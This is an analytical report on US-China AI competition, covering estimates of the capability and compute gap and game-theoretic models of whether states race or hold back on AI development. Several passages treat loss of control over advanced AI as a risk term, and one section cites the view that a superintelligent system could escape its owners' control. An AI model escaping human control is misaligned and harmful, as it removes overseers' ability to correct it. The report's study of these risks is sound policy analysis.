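# How AI rivalry between states shapes the pace and choices of others

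## The competing states and what they compete over

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) as a product, and governments also treat it as a source of national power. The United States and China are far ahead of other states, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research organisation Epoch AI. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) lists the prizes as economic productivity, military leadership and global influence. Each government watches the other's efforts to advance AI, from research grants to military projects, and adjusts its own partly in response.

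Many people conclude that competition between major states makes AI progress hard to slow and close to impossible to halt. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because after that, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports. Chinese policymakers say that American chip restrictions are already slowing them down, according to a researcher cited in Prensa Libre's *Xi Jinping y Donald Trump buscan una IA segura*. The United States therefore fears losing its lead, while China sees nothing it can give up because it is already behind.

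The claim combines three questions. Does rivalry raise the pace, so that capabilities, spending or deployment grow faster than they would without a rival? Does it change the choices states and firms make about safety testing, publishing their models and military use? And does it block restraint, meaning any deliberate slowing or limiting of AI development? The answers may differ, since commercial competition might supply nearly all of the speed while fear of a foreign rival could still defeat every proposal to slow down.

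### Who competes, and what governments control

Companies build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable models of a given moment. They also own most of the world's compute, the computing power that trains and runs those models. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it, by Epoch AI's count of chips. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese companies include giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Z.ai took in only $105 million in 2025, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), and 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic make.

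A government that wants more AI, or less of it, has to work through companies. It can fund them through grants, tax relief or state investment. It can also decide which chips cross its borders. In January 2026 Washington approved sales to China of the H200, one of the top chips from the American designer Nvidia, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government also issues permits for power stations and data centres, buys AI for its army and agencies, and writes the rules on testing and liability. It can even decide who gets access to a model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of safety and national security concerns.

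None of these powers trains a model, but several could prevent one from being trained. A leading state that wanted a halt would probably have the means to impose it within its own borders. It is less clear whether the state could bring itself to do so while a rival carried on.

### Three competitions under one name

Talk of an "AI race" usually covers at least three contests.

Speed matters most in the contest to build the most capable models. People often see the prize as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, along with a first-mover advantage, the extra gain from reaching it before a rival. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues collect papers by specialists who debate whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race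 itself.

The contest to spread AI through the economy, at home and abroad, rewards low prices and convenience, so a model half a year behind the frontier can win if it is cheap and good enough. Most Chinese firms release their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, connects this openness with China's industrial strength. Foreign governments are also customers. Z.ai has helped Malaysia build AI infrastructure that the country itself controls, and Humain, a company with Saudi state backing, hired the Chinese firm MiniMax to build a national platform, Prensa Libre reports.

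States also compete to put AI into weapons, intelligence work and cyber operations. Much of this happens in secret, and public chatbot rankings give only a faint idea of who is ahead.

An agreement to stop training larger models would pause the first contest but not the other two. According to Qian, opponents of a slowdown in Washington believe that the United States is good at the frontier and China is good at everything downstream, so they fear that only the United States would lose its edge in a pause. Qian thinks they overrate China's downstream strengths because they mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. But their underlying reasoning is sound enough, since how much a state loses from a pause depends on which contest it expects to win.

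### How large the gap is

Chinese models trail American ones by roughly half a year. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. China's best have followed seven months later on average, with a range of four to fourteen months, in data that run to December 2025. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to the article, the gap had probably widened since then, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the firm Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. (Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat.) In early December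 80,000 Hours put the gap at six and a half months.

Other sources say the gap has almost disappeared. Stanford University's AI Index judged in April 2026 that it had "effectively closed", because the top American model led by only 2.7 per cent (Business Today, 2026). In October Bloomberg Intelligence found a difference of 3 per cent on the LiveBench test, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, although only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

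Part of this disagreement comes from the units. On a test that the best models nearly max out, months of progress shrink to a few points. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model scored 97 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a non-public set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote itself, it scored 44 against 78. To put such results on one scale CAISI borrowed a method from exam design. Each AI model *i* gets an ability θ, each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

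p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The method distinguishes models mainly by the tasks that only some of them solve. On CAISI's rescaled version, each 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than ten times as high. From the trend, CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months.

Who picks the tests also matters. DeepSeek's own selection implied a lag of about two months for the same model. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared developers' figures with verified ones and found that self-reported scores were five percentage points too high, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. It put the gap between the two countries at 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, depending on the metric. Many labs buy training data for the tests on which they trail, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, and this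 raises their scores faster than their general ability. CAISI also has a stake in the results. Its duties include assessing "adversary AI systems", and it describes itself as part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. In its favour, it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

The gap also varies by field and by month. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead may have collapsed. By mid-September the model had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In cyber operations it had never been close to the strongest models. Given 41 real software flaws, it turned none into an attack that seizes control of the target, while the strongest models managed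 20 on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Some of the smaller estimates measure a different gap. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate of four to seven months from Britain's AI Security Institute, but this is the gap between open-weight and closed models. It looks like a gap between countries only because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

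The best-supported estimate at the end of 2026 is that China trails the United States by six to eight months in general capability. People inside Chinese labs have not claimed a smaller gap. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported in January that Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 per cent.

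The gap is far wider in compute. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reproduces Epoch's estimates, which rest on customs and production records: from 2022 to June 2026 the United States received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power and China less than 10 per cent. The American share rose from 60–63 per cent a year in 2022–2024 to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China's share was higher by number of chips, at 18 per cent, but its chips are weaker. Other estimates of the ratio between American and Chinese compute range from about five to one in TRT Haber's *ABD ve Çin arasındaki yapay zeka yarışı* to 16 to one at 80,000 Hours. One likely reason they differ is that a chip in Malaysia can belong to an American firm and be used by a Chinese one.

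Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. They attribute much of the difference between that expected lag and the actual one to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian doubts that this advantage helps much at the frontier. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and power can't be used to train models without advanced chips and memory. Cheap electricity mainly lets Chinese firms run less efficient chips. In deployment, each country leads on some measures. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. But TRT Haber reports that Chinese models lead in processing volume in some real-world usage data because they are cheap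 and developers can adapt them.

The United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that VOA covered. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

### The security dilemma

International relations scholars use an old idea, the security dilemma, to explain why no lead feels sufficient. When one state takes steps to make itself safer, another feels less safe and responds in kind. No world government can guarantee either side's good behaviour, so each has to prepare for the worst, and both can end up less secure even though neither wanted a fight.

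Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of this trap depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. If they look different, a peaceful state can build fortifications, and its neighbour can see that these can't be used to invade. If they look alike, anything the state buys could be meant for an attack, so it has no easy way to show what it intends. If attacking is also easier than defending, waiting is dangerous, and Jervis considered this combination the worst case.

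AI is dual-use in important respects. A model that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or intruders exploit them. A data centre training a medical model looks the same from outside as one training a military planning model, and its owner can switch between the two without altering the building.

Jervis's theory fits AI only partly. He was writing about arms, which states buy for security, whereas firms in both countries would build much of this AI for profit even if the two governments were friends. Some military uses, such as swarms of armed drones, are easy to distinguish from civilian ones, and one proposal in the collection by Mitre and colleagues is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. A state also gains nothing from a rival's new missile, but it can download a rival's open-weight model. Nobody has settled whether AI favours attack or defence.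 The theory also assumes that both states mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants superiority for its own sake, its rival is right to be afraid, and reassurance will not remove that fear.

### Four terms from game theory

Arguments about whether states can stop racing use a few terms from game theory. Racing here means giving up some safety to move faster because a rival might get there first. To illustrate the terms, suppose two shops in a village each decide whether to open on Sundays. Sunday opening costs wages and brings the village no extra trade, but a shop that opens alone takes customers from the other. The table shows one shop's weekly profit in hundreds of euros.

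| This shop's choice | Other shop closes | Other shop opens |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 6 | 2 |
| Open | 9 | 5 |
| Open, if villagers punish a shop that opens alone | 5 | 5 |

In the first two rows, opening is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a shop's best choice whatever the other shop does. A shop that opens earns 9 instead of 6 if the other stays closed, and 5 instead of 2 if the other opens. Both shops therefore open and earn 5 each, although each would earn 6 if both stayed closed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both shops opening is an equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing its choice alone.

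Now suppose that when only one shop opens on Sunday, villagers resent it for breaking the quiet and take some of their weekday custom out of town. The third row then replaces the second. A shop now does better to close if the other closes (6 against 5), and still does better to open if the other opens (5 against 2). This is a coordination game, which some authors call a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, both closed and both open, and which one the shops reach depends on what each expects of the other. A shopkeeper who is certain that the neighbour will stay closed will also stay closed, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the same shopkeeper would open.

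## When racing is the best reply to a rival

An AI power may do better to race whatever its rival does, or it may prefer to hold back if it can rely on its rival to do the same. Which is true depends on how much a state gains by finishing first, how much speed improves its chances, and how much damage haste could do. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the models use invented units. They are useful for finding when the best choice changes from restraint to racing, and which assumption causes the change.

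### A danger that both states share

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a deliberately simple model at RAND, an American research organisation. Two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. The state that gets AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a payoff B from using the technology later. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower state comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either state accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, war between great powers or loss of control over the AI.

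Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A state that does the same expects 0.5A + 0.5B. Accelerating lifts its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it then expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from accelerating:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

A state's expected gain from accelerating is the improvement in its odds of finishing first multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If this gain exceeds c, which is what the state gives up by accelerating, then accelerating is the best reply even to a restrained rival, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is less than c, restraint is the best reply to restraint, and they are in a coordination game.

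If the rival accelerates, the state faces the same danger, c, whether or not it accelerates too. Holding back yields xA + (1 − x)B − c and accelerating yields 0.5A + 0.5B − c, so accelerating is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), however large c is.

The table shows one state's expected payoff when A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3.

| This state's choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
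| Baseline, c = 1 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Accelerate, c = 1 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Baseline, c = 3 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Accelerate, c = 3 | 4.6 | 3 |

In this example, better odds are worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. With c = 1, both states accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. With c = 3, a state that trusts its rival to hold back does the same, because it gets 6 by holding back and only 4.6 by accelerating.

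Whether racing is the best reply depends on more than the danger. If the slower state's chance of winning fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the better odds from racing would be worth 3.2, and a loss of 3 would no longer deter a state from racing. If the chance stayed at 0.3 but second place were worth 6 instead of 2, the better odds would be worth only 0.8, and a loss of 1 would be enough to deter it. A government that expects to live tolerably with a rival's AGI therefore has less reason to race, even if it has never considered AI safety.

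In the coordination game, each state still has to guess what the other will do. Given these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 53 per cent with c = 3 and would be 10 per cent with c = 16. So a greater danger helps, because a state can reasonably hold back even when it is less confident that its rival will.

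### What changes when states can respond

AI development takes years, and states can react to each other along the way. Abraham and colleagues therefore also let the game run over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to appear with probability p. Both states then collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and play on. Write r₀ for a state's return when both hold back, r₁ when it accelerates alone and r₂ when both accelerate. If the states must choose one speed and stick to it, mutual restraint is stable when

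((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < r₀ − r₁

The bracket is the gain from the one-shot game. When AGI is far off, p is close to 1, so the bracket has little weight and the choice depends mainly on the interim returns. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation becomes easier if slow development yields higher returns in the meantime. That condition is doubtful for AI, since a faster developer would normally have better products to sell. Ordinary commerce could therefore turn a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3 and p = 0.9, for example, mutual restraint breaks down once accelerating alone earns more than about 0.16 extra per round.

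The prospects improve if states can punish. Under a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate for good. The threat is believable because accelerating is the best reply to acceleration anyway. Restraint then holds when

c + (p/(1 − p))(r₀ − r₂) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(r₁ − r₂)

A state that cheats gains better odds only if AGI arrives in the same round, so the formula multiplies that gain by 1 − p. If the interim returns are equal and c = 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma in the table, restraint survives as long as p is above 0.375. This means the chance of AGI arriving before the rival can respond must stay below 62.5 per cent.

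A "round" in this reading lasts as long as a state needs to notice cheating and react, so the result depends on verification. It also depends on how close AGI is. Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed but acknowledge that in practice it may change as knowledge accumulates. If AGI becomes more likely with each round, the threat of retaliation deters cheating well at first but poorly near the end, when a cheating state might build AGI before others could respond.

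### A danger that depends on who wins

In the RAND model, a careful state gains nothing from its care once its rival has accelerated. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes that assumption. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work).

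Each state in their model either pauses or races. A state's safety level s is the probability that the superintelligence it builds stays under control, and it equals 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The leader has a capability lead Δ over the follower, and σ measures how unpredictable the contest is. When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

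A state's chance of winning is one half when it has no lead and approaches certainty as its lead grows. Racing while a rival pauses has the same effect as adding 1 − s, here 0.15, to the state's own capability. If the two states are equal and σ = 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means that the loser gets nothing. Loss of control costs both states C. State i, facing state j, expects

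P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

The danger now comes from the winner's safety level alone. Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing, and solving for C, gives the cost at which a state should switch. Let β = (1 − s)/σ, and let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, pausing is the best reply when

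C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−β)) × q − 1

and if the rival races, when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^β − 1) × q − 1

The leader and the follower have different values of q, so there are four thresholds. Roussel and colleagues use them to map four outcomes. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. "Trust" is a coordination game. In "Subversion" the leader pauses while the follower races.

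The following figures are calculated from the paper's formulas, assuming W = 1, σ = 0.1, s = 0.85 and equal capability. Mutual restraint becomes stable once C passes about 1.6, meaning that losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Pausing is the better reply to a racing rival only when C is above about 8.9. Between those two values, the states are in the "Trust" outcome.

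If the leader has an advantage of 0.3 and C = 2, it wins 95 times in 100 when both states make the same choice. The follower expects 0.05 from pausing and 0.10 from racing, even with the danger included, so it races. The leader expects 0.76 from pausing against a racing follower and 0.51 from racing too, so it pauses, and it still wins 82 per cent of the time. The follower would also pause if C rose above about 3.9. Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down by as much as they lead has the same structure.

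These thresholds vary considerably with the other inputs. With equal capability again, lowering W to 0.7 reduces them from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives a state less of an advantage when luck has more influence on who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so "unpredictability" is a better name.

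The figure of 0.85 is also shaky. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent danger from surveys in which researchers estimated the odds of catastrophic outcomes from AI. The model requires a different quantity, the extra danger that racing adds to careful development. If racing added a danger of only 5 per cent, equal states would need a C of about 2.9 for mutual restraint to be stable, nearly twice the value needed at 15 per cent.

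### Why the two models disagree, and what neither of them stops

In the RAND model, by Abraham and colleagues, the best reply to a rival that races is always to race, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model it can be restraint. The models disagree only because they make different assumptions about who causes the danger. In the RAND model, every state suffers the harm c as soon as any state accelerates, so a state facing a racer can't make itself safer by holding back. That might be right if the danger is war, or a cyberweapon that leaks from a rushed programme. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful state averts the catastrophe if it wins, so its care is worth something even while its rival hurries. That fits a danger that comes only from the first superintelligence. The model also assumes that the loser then gives up, though Roussel and colleagues concede that a beaten state might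 go on to build its own.

Neither model includes a halt to development. Abraham and colleagues assume that one state will develop AGI even if both keep to the baseline. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states that "pause" still have an expected payoff of 0.5 each, because one of them will go on to win a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. Their title refers to a moratorium, an agreed or declared stop to a defined kind of development, but the payoffs better fit slower and safer development. A state that stopped would give up the benefits of superintelligence along with its dangers, so the model makes restraint look more attractive than a real stop would be.

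An essay from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, does include a real stop. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get zero. If someone builds it, there is a chance d that the winner loses control, which costs everyone D. Otherwise the winner takes a gain G from the loser. A state whose rival has stopped therefore expects (1 − d)G − dD from building alone, which is worth doing only if

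d < G/(G + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold probability of doom is 10 per cent. Below it the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a coordination game, which the writer calls a stag hunt. The writer is responding to Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent. By this formula, Ash is right only if doom is no worse than victory is good.

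The formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, because a state whose rival has stopped has no loss to fear. Dread of coming second therefore can't by itself create a prisoner's dilemma. It does raise the assurance a state would want before stopping, and building remains the best reply to a rival that keeps building, as it was at RAND.

One good objection from readers of the essay is that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning about as much as he fears doom. Racing is then his best reply as long as the risk of doom is below 50 per cent. The writer adds that if winning brings more than losing takes away, and doom is unlikely, both sides prefer racing each other to stopping together, so they have no dilemma to escape. Some opponents of a slowdown probably see AI this way, and trust between Washington and Beijing would not change their minds.

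### How much trust a trust dilemma needs

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that two states racing towards superintelligence are in a coordination game, or trust dilemma. They accept the race advocates' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. Given these premises, they see three dangers in building it. A rival that expects to be at the owner's mercy has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. The few people in command of it could overturn their own country's democracy. They conclude that, on these premises, a state has no reason to build superintelligence if it believes its rival will hold back.

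Their own example shows that a little doubt is enough to upset this. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. Because building carries the smaller risk, a state that puts its survival first will build. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent.

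Katzke and Futerman reply that verification could be "far from perfect and still enable cooperation", because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table gives a trust dilemma only if one reads each pair of numbers in the reverse of the usual order.) With these payoffs, a state needs only 11 per cent confidence that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. If the payoff for racing alone is 9 instead of 2, the game is still a trust dilemma, but the required confidence rises to 50 per cent. The argument therefore depends mostly on how bad it would be to build superintelligence alone.

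Going on alone after a rival stops may be less bad than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They trace part of the danger to haste, and a state whose rival had really stopped could test for years. Its chance of losing control of its AI might then fall well below 10 per cent. The rival might still attack, or a small group might still seize power at home. But someone who thinks control is the main problem, and that time solves it, should be more tempted to go on alone than Katzke and Futerman's payoffs imply.

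Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt the premise that Katzke and Futerman grant, that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest. (Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors, so the two papers aren't fully independent.) In RAND's terms, they expect a smaller A − B and a larger c, both of which favour restraint. Together with Katzke and Futerman's critique, theirs covers both the case in which the prize is decisive and the case in which it isn't. The two critiques are less likely to persuade a government that thinks the prize is huge and the AI easy to control. By its own estimates, such a government is in a prisoner's dilemma, and an argument for restraint would first have to change its estimate of the danger.

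### When the rival is certain to go ahead

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker result: even a very large shared danger does nothing to stop the race. In his model two states are close to deploying AGI. Deployment costs I and succeeds safely with probability π, in which case the AGI is worth V and the follower gets a share S of that value. If it fails, both states lose D. The payoffs are

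Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead when V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], but deployment is worth its risks only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

Suppose, for illustration, that I = 1, π = 0.8, D = 20 and V = 5, and that the follower gains nothing. The leader then expects −1 and the follower −4, so each state prefers to lead even though it expects a loss from doing so. If D doubles to 40, they expect −5 and −8. Leading is still better by 3, although both states now expect much larger losses.

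If neither state deploys, both get zero, which is better than −1. Tan leaves this third possibility out of his comparison because he assumes that the rival's advance is already under way. He says this is why his result differs from RAND's, since Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins. The results don't really conflict, because the danger also cancels out in the RAND model once the rival has accelerated. Tan works out what a state should do when it is sure that its rival will go ahead, but he doesn't address whether it should be sure.

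The models therefore differ on what a "warning shot", an AI disaster short of total catastrophe, would do. Tan predicts that it wouldn't stop the race, because D cancels out however large it looks. In the other models, a scare raises c or C, possibly by enough to put the states in a coordination game. Which prediction holds depends on whether the accident also changes what each government expects of the other. As evidence about present behaviour, Tan cites the closing of OpenAI's long-term safety team in 2024, but this doesn't settle the question because it was a decision by a company, not a government.

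Tan's model explains why worry about AI can speed a state up. Suppose a state thinks it would deploy safely with probability 0.8 and its rival with only 0.7. With D = 20, leading becomes more attractive by 20 × 0.1 = 2, and this bonus grows the more the state fears catastrophe. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. This reasoning holds only if the state stays careful while it hurries, and racing puts that in doubt.

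To change these payoffs, Tan proposes that states post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, though he concedes that no one could raise the full sum, 2D. He also proposes promising the follower a share of the prize. With the numbers above, a 44 per cent share would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states together. Governments would have to believe that the winner of the race to AGI would keep this promise, and it would be hard to enforce against a winner that dominated its rival in every field.

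*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a shorter argument to conclude that states face a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a positive number, ψ. Work on safety slows capability down, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But this measure of security has no term for catastrophe, so a state that maximises it could never have a reason to be careful. It is also unclear that such states face a prisoner's dilemma, because if they are equally capable and ψ is below 1, slowing down together makes both less secure by their own measure.

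### Rivalry without a finish line

All of these models have a prize that someone wins. An older model has none. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and tried to put the causes of war into equations. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets it out, the arms levels X and Y of two countries change over time according to

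dX/dt = kY − aX + g

dY/dt = lX − bY + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which that country's arms grow. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", the drag that a country's own spending puts on further growth. The constants g and h are "grievance", a motive to arm that doesn't depend on the other's arms. For AI, one could read X and Y as spending, and g and h as everything that would drive that spending without a foreign rival, including profit.

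Spending settles when both rates of change are zero. If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10, then X = 0.5Y + 10 and Y = 0.5X + 10, so each side spends 20. If neither side reacted to the other, each would spend 10, so these reactions double total spending.

Now suppose that the second country loses its motive, so that h falls to zero. It still reacts to its neighbour, and its spending settles at 6.7. The first country's motives haven't changed, but its spending falls from 20 to 13.3 because it has less to react to. In Richardson's model, then, a country answers its neighbour's restraint with some restraint of its own, which is a counterexample to the claim that rivals always exploit restraint. But these reductions last only because the second country's motive changed. If it cut its spending once and still wanted as much as before, both countries would drift back to 20.

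Spending settles only if fatigue outweighs reaction, meaning ab is greater than kl. With k and l at 0.9, each side would spend 100, and above 1 spending would grow without limit. Additional rivals make unlimited growth more likely. If three countries each react to the others with a strength of 0.6, spending would settle between any two of them but keep growing with all three.

Richardson's equations describe, in his words, "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A government that did stop to think might see a rival's pause as an opportunity, as in the RAND model with c = 1. Richardson's model suits a competition in which governments can tolerate being somewhat behind and adjust their budgets from year to year. The spread of AI through the economy and much military procurement look like that, but a contest for a single decisive breakthrough does not.

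The evidence for the equations is thin even for weapons. Richardson tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. But as Smith points out, forces inside each country could explain that growth equally well, even if neither side was reacting to the other. Most surveys of later studies find limited evidence of a stable reaction. India and Pakistan seemed to show one between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern ended at about the time both became nuclear powers.

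AI spending poses the same problem. If American and Chinese spending rise together, k and l may be large, or both countries may have found AI profitable. With k and l at only 0.1, each side in the example would spend 11.1 instead of 10, almost all of it for domestic reasons. Spending could rise on both sides in either case, so evidence that one government changed a decision because of something its rival did would be more useful.

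Smith also reports an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's approach fails for technologies with increasing returns, where each further investment yields more than the last. AI may be such a technology if AI systems speed up AI research. Fatigue would then do little to slow the race. But such a race can settle at any of several levels, and an agreement might move two states from a high level to a low one.

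### States are not single players

In nearly all of these models, "the United States" or "China" has one set of payoffs and picks one action. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies, though in practice governments can mostly only push or block them. Roussel and colleagues admit the problem under the heading of "nested games". They note that an American governing party is also playing to keep power over a four-year election cycle, and may choose what helps it now over what serves the country later. Among Richardson's critics, who went further, Dieter Senghaas (quoted by Smith) thought that the internal demands of a country's own armaments policy drove its weapons programmes, and that the idea of action and reaction was "at least highly dubious, if not completely false".

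This objection can change the result of the RAND formula. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, better odds were worth 1.6, and damage of 3 was enough to make mutual restraint stable. Suppose the government expects any disaster to happen after it has left office and counts only half of the damage. It then weighs a loss of 1.5 against a gain of 1.6, so it accelerates. The government is in a prisoner's dilemma even though the country as a whole is in a coordination game. A company that collects much of the prize and bears a small part of the damage would be even more eager to accelerate.

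Models that treat a state as a single player can also overstate its incentive to race. Suppose shareholders would take half of the gain from coming first, and a government answers to voters who would bear all of the danger. Better odds of coming first are then worth 0.8 to the government, so even a harm of 1 would deter it from racing. Because states contain many players, we can't infer a country's payoffs from its national interest, and a change of government could change them. This doesn't show whether racing is more or less likely than the models suggest.

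This weakens one of the more hopeful arguments for restraint. Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite expert letters, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. But C in their model is the cost as the deciding state sees it, and public worry raises C only as far as it influences the people who decide.

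Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states in a trust dilemma could rely on each other if each showed that it was reliably rational, since neither would then have a reason to cheat. A government may be able to show this about itself, but not about its successor, or about a company or army laboratory that it doesn't fully control. This complicates the dilemma, because the rival state has to judge all of them together.

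## What states know, misjudge and copy from each other

A government sets its pace partly by what it believes about a rival's progress, and it often builds on technology that the rival developed first. Secrecy affects both. In an early model of an AI race, openness can intensify the race, even though it leaves states with less to guess about each other.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

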